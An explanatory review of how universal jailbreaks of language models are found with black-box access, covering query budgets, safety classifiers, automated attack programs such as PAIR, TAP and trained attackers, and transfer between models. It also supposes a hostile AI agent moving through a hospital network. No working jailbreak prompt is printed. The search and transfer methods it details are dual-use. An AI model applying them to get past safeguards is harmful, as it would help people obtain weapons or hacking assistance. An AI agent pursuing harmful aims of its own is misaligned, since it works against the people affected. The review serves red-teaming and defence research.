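# Universal jailbreaks of language models through black-box access: how many queries they take, and why defenders who meet a hostile AI rarely get them

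## What a universal jailbreak is and what black-box access allows

A universal jailbreak is a single prompting method that gets a safety-trained language model to answer many different requests that its developer has forbidden. People who look for one usually have black-box access, which means they can send text to the model and read its replies but cannot see its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or other inner workings. So they try a prompt, read the reply, change the prompt and try again, sometimes hundreds of thousands of times.

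AI companies pay testers to search for universal jailbreaks this way because the companies can fix the weaknesses that testers report. A defender facing a hostile AI system, meaning a deployed system that is acting against them, might also hope to find a universal jailbreak. Their chances depend largely on how many tries they get and what they learn from each one.

### Two layers of protection

An aligned model is a language model trained to follow its developer's rules, including a rule to refuse harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Anthropic, gives the example of Claude, which the company trained to refuse questions about producing biological weapons. The refusal comes from the same network that would otherwise write the answer. It is learned behavior, and it has gaps. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces hand-written jailbreaks to two of them. Some prompts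 look unlike anything in the safety training, but the model still understands them. Others bring the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse.

The other layer is a safety classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Companies that host their own models usually add protections of this kind on top of the training, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, describes a system in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply. The output classifier scores the reply after every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. In an automated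 test on jailbreak attempts kept out of the classifiers' training, the model alone refused 14% of the attempts, and the model with both classifiers refused more than 95%.

Attackers also learned to get past classifiers that read only the output, by having the model disguise its answer in harmless-looking wording. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt that produced it. A successful input against a service with both layers therefore has to get the model to comply and get the exchange past the classifier.

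### From one answer to many

A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks are narrow framings that extract the answer to one question and fail on the next. Sharma and colleagues reserve the word "universal" for a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. The approach may be automated, so a universal jailbreak can be a procedure that rewrites each new request rather than one fixed string of text. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines it as a function, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give.

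"Universal" here means universal within a subject. A method that gets a model to answer chemistry questions may not work for hacking questions. Most of the universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found by random search worked in only one of the five subjects they tested.

Testers also differ on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Cunningham and colleagues refer to a majority of the target questions. Timm and colleagues require at least 75% of the requests in a subject, or 54 of 72. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) is stricter, requiring one prompt to get all five biosafety questions answered from a clean chat without setting off moderation. A prompt that worked on 80% of requests would pass Timm and colleagues' test but fail OpenAI's. The number of queries two searches took can therefore be compared fairly only if both used the same standard.

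Breadth matters because the attacker Sharma and colleagues have in mind is a non-expert attempting a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon. This person needs detailed help at most of the steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. If the project takes 20 answers, a method that works on half of all requests leaves about ten missing, while one that works on 95% leaves about one.

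Clymer and colleagues put the same point in terms of time. Let *Q* be the number of requests a person would get through per day with an unguarded model, and *E(r)* the total time spent evading safeguards in order to get *r* requests answered. The project then takes

*r/Q + E(r)*

days instead of *r/Q*. Take 20 requests at four a day, which is five days' work without safeguards. If every request needs its own jailbreak and each jailbreak costs two days, *E* is 40 days and the project takes 45. If one universal jailbreak costs ten days to find and then works on everything, the project takes 15. (These figures are invented, and Clymer and colleagues call their own a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The shape of *E* is what counts: it climbs with every request in the narrow case and goes flat after the discovery in the universal one.)

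None of this holds for harms that take only one or two requests. A narrow jailbreak is enough to cause them, and Clymer and colleagues concede that their style of safety argument is hard to make for such cases.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to change what the system does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user's intentions, from jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intentions of the model's developer.

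Writers disagree about whether jailbreaks are a form of prompt injection. NIST's glossary entry for *prompt injection* covers any attack that exploits the combination of untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party, which would include a user overriding an application's built-in instructions. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, follow the software-security group OWASP in treating jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. When an earlier NIST report did the same, the software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called it a misclassification.

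The version in Nasr and colleagues is more useful for comparing searchers, because it depends on the searcher's position relative to the system. Someone under attack from an AI system is seldom its user. Unless the system converses with them, they may only be able to send it anything by leaving text where it will read it. This is an attempt at prompt injection, whatever they hope the text will do, and they may never see a reply.

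### What the searcher can see

A query is one input sent to the target system. Feedback is what the searcher learns from the query, which may be a score, a written reply, or only the fact that something blocked the input. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which differ mainly in how much the feedback reveals.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has this access.

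An attacker with score-only access cannot look inside the model but receives the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. These can show progress that isn't visible in the text. If a change of wording lowers the probability of an opening refusal from 99% to 97%, the model will almost certainly still refuse, but the attacker knows that the change helped.

An attacker with output-only access sees just the finished text, so the two refusals in that example look alike. Nasr and colleagues call both of the restricted levels black-box, while Luo and Han reserve the term for text output alone. NIST lists withholding such probabilities and capping the total number of queries a user may send among the measures that can weaken some attacks.

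That cap is one source of a query budget, the number of queries a searcher can make before money, time or access runs out. A success rate is hard to interpret without its budget, because extra tries can raise it considerably. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks under fixed budgets, which they justify by the cost of queries and the risk of detection, and counted a forbidden request as answered if any try within the budget succeeded. They also sent the plain requests repeatedly with no attack. Vicuna, an older and weakly protected model, answered 58% of these within 5 tries and 98% within 80, because its replies vary at random and one lapse is enough. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 5% to 9% over the same range.

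Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they studied more than 90% of the time. They deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how little computing that would take. We therefore can't assume their success rates hold for an attacker who has twenty tries.

### Search cost and use cost

The number of queries needed to find a jailbreak is separate from the number needed to use it. For example, a search might take 10,000 queries and produce a method that then needs one query per request.

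| Later uses | Search queries per use | Total queries per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

The search takes the same effort in every row. That effort is prohibitive for somebody who needs a single answer, but it adds almost nothing per answer for somebody who will reuse the method thousands of times. The person using the method may not have to do the search at all. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful aims may find jailbreaks and share them, after which everyone else's effort per answer is close to that in the bottom row.

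Timm and colleagues have estimated the search cost in dollars. They imagine an attacker who draws candidate prompts at random from a large pool of known techniques and tests each one. The cost is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of candidates tried before one works, times the attempts spent on each candidate. The attacker spends much of the money confirming that a method works reliably. Distinguishing a method that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time, with conventional error rates, takes 103 test requests. An attacker can save money by first screening each candidate on 8 requests and running the long test only if at least half succeed. For Grok 4.5, the weakest model in the comparison, screening cut the median cost across the five subjects from $925 to $164.

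For two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no universal jailbreak, and they estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,200 per subject. That minimum applies only to their procedure, which assumes an attacker who already has their software and leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. They describe adaptive attacks as more expensive to run but particularly effective against the best-defended models. Some developers explicitly aim to raise the cost of the search. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued during a 2026 dispute over that model, Anthropic gives its goal as making universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce".

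Besides requiring extra queries, a jailbreak may make the model worse at its job if the prompt is contorted. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so defenders would be unwise to rely on it.

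### Two searchers

A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Permission gives the team repeated access. OpenAI's bounty programme opened for applications on 23 April 2026 and kept testing of GPT-5.5 open until 27 July, on a platform set up for the purpose, and OpenAI later doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype that Sharma and colleagues describe, and more than 3,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues even recommend keeping a red team's accounts open after behaviour that would get an ordinary user banned. The testers are told when they would have been banned, the evaluators add the delay a ban would have caused to their score, and the testers keep searching. A red team can also spread its costs over many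 potential attacks, since one discovery lets the developer repair a weakness that any number of attackers could have used.

Now suppose a hospital's security staff notice an AI agent moving through their network. A criminal may be directing it, or it may be pursuing some harmful aim of its own. The staff did not choose the model and may not know which one it is. They have no account on the service that runs it, they can't start a fresh chat after a failed attempt, and the agent may be gone within the hour. If they found a prompt that stopped it, they might use that prompt only once.

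## How replies from the model guide the search for a jailbreak

To find a jailbreak, searchers send a prompt, read the reply, judge how close it came to the forbidden answer, then change the prompt and try again. Each round uses one query. The number of rounds they need depends on how likely any single prompt is to work and how much they can learn from a failure.

### One model attacking another

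Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, automated this loop with a program called PAIR. An attacker model writes a prompt meant to get the target model to answer one forbidden request. The target replies, and a judge model assesses whether it complied. If it didn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what went wrong, and tries again. The attacker has the history of its attempts, but the program starts a new conversation with the target for every prompt, so earlier failures can't affect the next reply.

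PAIR runs 30 of these searches in parallel, each with at most three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues settled on many short searches after trying longer ones. Most jailbreaks came in the first or second round, and in searches of more than 50 rounds the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. Removing the written assessment lowered success against Vicuna only from 93% to 87%. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from the 30 fresh starts, and less of it from the attacker's use of feedback from earlier rounds.

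*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into a program called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every remaining prompt. A judge model discards variations that have strayed from the original request, and the program sends the rest to the target. The judge then scores the replies from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. Without the filtering before prompts are sent, TAP used 55.4 queries per request against GPT-4 Turbo instead of 22.5, and its success rate fell from 84% to 72%.

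Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two programs on 50 requests. The query counts are averages over all requests, including failures.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries | TAP: success | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

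When Mehrotra and colleagues judged the replies themselves instead of using GPT-4 as the judge, TAP's success rate fell to 74% against GPT-4 and 42% against Claude 3 Opus.

These counts are per request, on models from 2023 and 2024. Each success is one prompt that got one request answered, which is much less than a universal jailbreak.

The counts also depend on whether researchers include failed attempts. In their own test of PAIR against GPT-4, Chao and colleagues got 48 of 100 requests answered and reported an average of 23.7 queries per success. That average leaves out the 52 requests on which PAIR used all 90 queries without success. Counting those queries raises the average to about 121 per success. For an early Claude model, where PAIR succeeded on 3 of 100 requests, the same correction raises the average from 13.7 to about 2,900.

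### What a searcher can learn from one query

The most informative feedback is a numerical score from the target itself, such as its token probabilities. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes this as grey-box access. TAP's judge also assigns scores, but these are the searcher's own reading of a written reply and can't contain information that the reply lacks.

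When a jailbreak attempt fails, the target's written reply can show how it failed. The target might refuse outright, answer a harmless version of the question, or start to comply but stay vague, and each of these calls for a different revision. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses these differences. A judge estimates whether the reply engages with the request and how relevant, specific and complete it is. If the target engages more than before, the attacker works on specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise, it changes its approach.

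A searcher who learns only whether a classifier blocked the prompt gets at most one bit per query, the information in a fair coin toss. They usually get far less because the outcome is easy to predict. If one prompt in a thousand gets through, each query yields about 0.011 bits on average. On a hard request, as *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) points out, the classifier may flag every variation of the prompt, and then the searcher can't tell which changes helped.

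A searcher who gets no feedback can still send prompts they prepared earlier, and one may work, but they can't revise the prompts based on replies or know when to stop.

Feedback also passes through a judge, and a bad judge can ruin a search. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as TAP's judge, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge often labelled failed attempts as jailbreaks, so TAP stopped after 4.4 queries on average. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that the choice of judge hardly affected whether any of 25 tries with PAIR succeeded. The results are compatible because Panfilov and colleagues checked all the replies afterwards with a separate judge. In their set-up, a better judge helped only to pick out the best prompt.

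### What later tests found

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retested PAIR, TAP and nine other attacks on 200 requests, with up to 100 queries per request. Against GPT-4o, PAIR succeeded on 78.5% of requests and TAP on 85%. Against OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, PAIR succeeded on 41% of requests for one and 30.5% for the other, and TAP on 58% and 22.5%.

Best-of-N, one of the other attacks, makes random changes to the request and uses the replies only to check for success. Its success rate averaged 81.3% across the five targets, ahead of TAP at 70.3% and PAIR at 60.8%. On GPT-4o the order was reversed, with Best-of-N at 54.5%. The ranking also depended on the number of queries. On a small Llama model, TAP succeeded more often than Best-of-N after five queries (60.5% against 43.5%) but less often after 100 (91.5% against 96%).

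So reading the replies is most useful when queries are scarce, and on some targets it doesn't help much even then. One reason, He and colleagues suggest, is that the gpt-oss models refuse in nearly uniform language, which may give an attacker little to work with. The attacker they used was a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same replies.

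Tan and colleagues allowed only ten queries per request. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests, TAP on 15% and their own method on 19%. Against the older GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 39%, 67% and 78%. Their method also switches strategies and restarts stalled searches, so its lead can't be attributed to the richer feedback alone.

### Repeating an attack that seldom works

A searcher who learns nothing from failures can still succeed by persistence. If each try has the same probability *p* of working, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is

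1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.1%, twenty tries all fail with probability 0.999^20, or about 98%, which leaves about a 2% chance of success. A 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 tries, because 0.999^*n* = 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999.

| Chance that one try works | Chance of success in 20 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
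|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | about 30,000 |

Good feedback raises *p*, the chance that each try succeeds, during the search. If a searcher learned enough from the first twenty replies to raise *p* from 0.1% to 5%, another 59 tries would give them a 95% chance of at least one success.

Real tries are rarely independent with the same chance of success *p*, and when they aren't, the formula usually overestimates how often repeated tries succeed. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, tested an attack called LIAR, which uses a small, old language model (GPT-2) to add random endings to a forbidden request. Averaged over six targets, it succeeded on 33% of requests after one try, 60% after ten and 79% after 100. If every try had an independent 33% chance, ten tries would have succeeded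 on 98% of requests.

One reason for the shortfall is that some requests are much harder than others. If half of all requests have a 66% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average for a single try is 33%, but success levels off at 50% however many tries the searcher makes. With any mixture of easy and hard requests, repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts from the average.

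Attempts at the same request can also fail for a shared reason, for instance because they all come from one generator and resemble each other. In the extreme case, a searcher sends the same prompt twice to a model that always gives it the same reply, and learns nothing from the second query.

Beetham and colleagues also prove a bound on this kind of sampling. Let *ρ₀* be the model that generates the endings and *ρ*\* the best possible generator. After *N* samples, the gap between LIAR and the best generator is at most

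KL(*ρ*\*, *ρ₀*) / (*N* − 1).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is large when the best generator relies on endings that *ρ₀* rarely produces. If *ρ₀* never produces them, KL is infinite and the bound is no help. Otherwise, the bound roughly halves each time *N* doubles.

This gap doesn't measure how often the search fails. Suppose *ρ₀* produces a working ending once in 1,000 samples. A perfect generator would produce only those endings, making the divergence ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At *N* = 20 the bound is then 6.9/19, or 0.36, but the chance that all 20 samples fail is 98%. The theorem supports the general idea that more sampling gets closer to the best attack, but it doesn't establish how many queries a searcher needs. Beetham and colleagues also warn that the guarantees may not hold in real conditions and that rate limits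 can make large numbers of queries impractical.

False successes also accumulate with repetition. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that if a judge wrongly passes a fraction *ε* of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, the chance over 512 tries is 99.4%. When one of them checked the replies that a judge had passed for one attack, the attack's measured success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%.

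### Why improving a prompt costs more than trying it

Suppose a prompt works 1% of the time, and the searcher has a new version that might work 2% of the time. To find out whether it is really better, they have to run both versions many times and compare. The usual standards are 5% significance (a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

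*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two standards. With *p₁* = 0.01 and *p₂* = 0.02, this is

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

Testing both versions therefore takes about 4,600 queries in total. If the new version is twice as good, the searcher can expect about 69 successes, 23 from the old prompt and 46 from the new one. Someone who needed only one answer would have it long before the comparison finished.

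The comparison makes more sense for someone who will reuse the prompt. Doubling the success rate cuts the average number of tries per answer from 100 to 50, so the tries saved make up for the 4,600 queries after about 92 further answers.

Comparing two versions of a prompt is hardest at the start of a search, when nearly everything fails, so a numerical score from the target helps most then. In the earlier example, where the refusal probability falls from 99% to 97%, a searcher who sees only whether the model refused needs about 760 queries for each version, while one who sees token probabilities needs a single query for each. Telling a 10% success rate from a 50% rate takes only about 17 queries for each version, even without a score.

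The figure of 2,300 applies to a searcher who sees only success or failure and wants to be reasonably sure before moving on. A searcher can also accept less certainty. TAP keeps or drops each prompt based on a single reply, so it will sometimes keep a prompt that succeeded by luck and drop a good one. A written reply may also show why a prompt failed, making a statistical test unnecessary.

### Attackers that learn from training

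PAIR and TAP start from scratch on every request because they don't change the attacker model. Limbach and colleagues instead train the attacker, with a method they call Indirect Harmfulness Optimization. The attacker writes thousands of prompts for a set of training requests, the target replies, and a judge scores each reply for harmfulness. The program then pairs high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones and adjusts the attacker's weights to make the high-scoring kind more likely. The improved attacker writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats. Only the attacker's weights change, so black-box access to the target is enough.

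This method needs a judge that gives graded scores. If the attacker has never succeeded on a request, a yes-or-no judge would return "no" every time, and the attacker would have no higher-scoring prompts to learn from. TAP, however, did about as well with a yes-or-no judge (86%) as with a 10-point scale (84%), probably because its attacker also reads the target's replies, while the trained attacker learns only from the scores.

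In the standard configuration, training runs for six cycles of 15,360 samples each, so the attacker sends about 92,000 prompts, or roughly 1,500 for each of the 60 training requests, before anyone uses it on a new request. Limbach and colleagues then gave the trained attacker up to 512 tries on each of 40 new requests. Against a Llama 3 model with a defence called circuit breakers, it succeeded on 72% of them, while the best competing attack managed 25%. The competing attacks also had 512 tries per request, but the comparison leaves out the 92,000 training queries. If we count those, the trained attacker used far more queries on this target than the competing attacks did.

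An attacker can be trained on a different model from the one it will attack. Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider screens requests with a content filter. An attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85% of requests within 128 tries, by the judge's count. One trained on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with published weights, reached 92.5%, and GLM's provider would have seen none of its training queries. This is an example of transfer, in which an attack succeeds on requests or models other than those it was developed on.

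A searcher can also shift work from the target to other models without training anything. ReNeLLM, the most efficient attack in a comparison by He and colleagues, averaged 3.9 queries to the target and succeeded on 98.7% of requests. But it may use its own models to rewrite and check a prompt many times before sending it. A low query count can therefore leave out a lot of work, and anyone repeating the result needs the time and equipment for that work too.

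### When the target is more capable than the attacker

How well an attacker uses replies depends partly on how capable it is. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would act as attackers without refusing. The researchers tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, using PAIR, TAP and two similar methods, with up to 25 tries per request. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

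More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target outscored the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe the pattern with a curve. Let logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and let the capability gap be the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. For a typical target,

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If the attacker and target are equally capable, the predicted success rate is about 31%. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. Against a target that scores 96%, that person's predicted success rate is about 7%.

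This is a correlation, and factors other than capability contribute to it. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually strict safety training. Newer models may also be harder to break because their developers have worked harder on safety. Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about low success rates in tests that use old attackers. Tan and colleagues attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 with Mixtral, an open model from 2023, and had success rates of 2% to 19%. A current model might do better.

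Panfilov and colleagues also warn that their curve may not hold for attackers trained specifically to find jailbreaks, and the GLM result suggests the warning was justified. The attacker there was built on an 8-billion-parameter model that had never been trained to hold a conversation, yet it succeeded against a much more capable target. It learned from tens of thousands of scored replies, which the searchers had to collect before they could attack anything new.

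## How one prompt comes to work on many requests and on other models

PAIR and TAP start a new search for every request. A universal jailbreak makes these repeated searches unnecessary. Some jailbreaks also work on models that the searcher never queried while developing the jailbreak.

### Why one weakness can cover many topics

The usual explanation is that a model learns something like a general judgement that a request is harmful, which it applies to poisons and malware alike, rather than learning to refuse each forbidden topic separately. A prompt that interferes with this judgement could then work on many topics, including ones the searcher never tried.

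Part of this explanation has experimental support. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that an earlier team led by Andy Arditi found that refusal in several open models depends on a single direction in their internal activity (the numbers a network computes as it reads). Removing that direction made the models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones.

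This is good evidence that refusals on different topics share a mechanism. It is less certain that jailbreak prompts work by disturbing that mechanism. Gohil (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks*, found that jailbreak prompts moved the internal activity of one small model, Llama-2-7B, on harmful requests towards the region associated with harmless ones. That fits the explanation, but it comes from one attack on one model. Angell and colleagues write that the specific mechanism jailbreaks exploit is unknown, and offer their own account as a hypothesis.

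Safeguards can also improve on one topic without improving on others. When an experienced red-teamer attacked Grok 4.3, Timm and colleagues counted ten universal jailbreaks for biology. The same set of attacks produced none for biology on its successor, Grok 4.5, but at least as many as before in every other subject. The developer had apparently strengthened the biology safeguards and left the others about as weak as they were.

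### Three ways to find a broad jailbreak

One approach is to demand breadth from the start. Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, searched for a suffix, a string added to the end of a request, that would work on 20 requests together. Their program changes random tokens in a suffix, and a small neural network trained on earlier results predicts which versions are worth sending. The program tries each of these on all 20 requests, and a judge model scores every reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The score of a suffix *x* is the average

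*S*(*x*) = [*f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + … + *f*₂₀(*x*)] / 20,

where *fᵢ*(*x*) is the score of the reply to request *i*. A suffix that works on only one request scores about 0.05 at most, so the search favours broader ones. In return, each version costs 20 queries instead of one. A budget of 25,000 queries, which Jawad and colleagues allowed for single requests, would cover only 1,250 versions.

They then tried the best suffix for each model on 50 new requests.

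| Target | Success on the 20 search requests | Success on 50 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 25% |

Most of the success carried over to new requests, which is direct evidence that a prompt can work beyond the requests it was developed on. The drop on GPT-4 Turbo suggests that its suffix was partly fitted to peculiarities of the 20 requests used in the search. The standard for success was also low. Jawad and colleagues counted a request as a success if the suffix worked on at least 20% of tries, so some of these requests would take five tries on average.

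Gohil's program, JCB, works on one request at a time and favors prompts that have succeeded on earlier ones. A language model writes 20 starting prompts, once. In each round, JCB picks an unanswered request at random and one of the prompts, replaces up to half of the prompt's words with synonyms and sends it to the target with the request. Each prompt starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 whenever it succeeds, and JCB picks prompts in proportion to their weights. Every prompt therefore starts with a 5% chance of being picked. If one succeeds five times while the others all fail, it has 6 of the 25 units of weight, and its chance rises to 24%.

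Across five Llama models, JCB averaged 3.42 queries per successful request, compared with 63.62 for PAIR and 59.18 for TAP. Gohil took the PAIR and TAP figures from another team's paper, and all three averages leave out queries used on requests that were never answered. On Llama-2-7B, JCB succeeded on 148 of 400 requests (37%), with a limit of 4,000 queries for the whole set. If it used all 4,000, it took about 27 queries per success counting failed requests, rather than the 4.69 that Gohil reports for that model. That limit still averages only ten queries per request, far below the 90 that PAIR may use on one.

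JCB benefits from reuse only once some prompt has worked. If every prompt fails, all the weights stay at 1 and JCB keeps choosing at random. It succeeded on 86% of requests against DeepSeek-V3.1 and 42% against GPT-4o, but on only 9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A searcher can also look for a reusable format, a fixed prompt with a blank for the request. Timm and colleagues assembled formats from 67 known techniques, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that the red-teamer put together from experience.

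| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Experience raised the hit rate 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini, the two weaker models. The expert red-teamer's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more of the five subjects. The red-teamer had not tailored them to any particular model, so this advantage came from knowing what had worked elsewhere. A searcher with that knowledge needs few queries because people have already made many to other models.

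### Moving a jailbreak to another model

A surrogate is a model that the searcher can query freely and uses in place of the real target. If a jailbreak transfers to the target, the searcher can do almost all of the search on the surrogate.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes a search called RAILS. It starts with a random string attached to a forbidden request. At each step, it tests 1,024 variations of the string on one or more open models and keeps the one that most increases the probability that the reply will begin by complying. When it attacks several models together, it runs for 600 to 1,000 steps, or roughly 600,000 to a million variations for a single request.

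A model may still refuse after a compliant opening, so the variation with the best score isn't always the best jailbreak. RAILS therefore selects 100 candidates, half for their scores and half from different stages of the search. It tests these on the open models and sends at most 20 successful ones to the target.

| Open models used for the search | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Success on GPT-4 Turbo | Success on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
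|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Nurlanov and colleagues' headline figures of 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2% are the best results for each target. No single set of surrogates achieved all three, and a searcher who couldn't experiment on the target wouldn't know which set to choose. The targets are old, and the tests didn't include separate input or output filters. RAILS finds a new string for each request, so these results show transfer between models but don't establish that any one string is universal.

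In other cases, people have moved a whole universal jailbreak to a new model without any further search. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it unchanged on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newer model refused every forbidden request when they asked directly, but answered all of them when they used the jailbreak. They estimate that this attack takes a person about 15 minutes.

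Both models come from the same developer, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between different companies' models. It may also be unusual, because Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well as companies patch them, and they usually adapted the underlying technique instead. However, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so it cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

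One jailbreak found in 2025 worked on models from more than one company. In August, a researcher building monitoring systems for AI agents wrote a prompt to generate training data for those systems, and in September noticed that it might also work as a jailbreak. After two or three hours of changes, it worked reliably on one model. Within about three days, it had worked on three of the four leading models the researcher tried, with no adjustments for each. The two or three hours don't include the work of writing the original prompt, which happened to have most of the necessary features already.

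The researcher later tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and hacking. It worked for 84% to 100% of the requests on the nine most vulnerable models, but for none on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5. The researcher also removed parts of the prompt one at a time. Removing one part lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the same prompt can evidently succeed on two models for partly different reasons.

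### When transfer works and when it fails

Angell and colleagues looked for ways to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will transfer to another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, collected ten replies to each prompt from each model, and compared all 380 pairs of source and target models. They measured a jailbreak's strength as a judge's average score over the ten replies.

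To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they identified the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and then calculated

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

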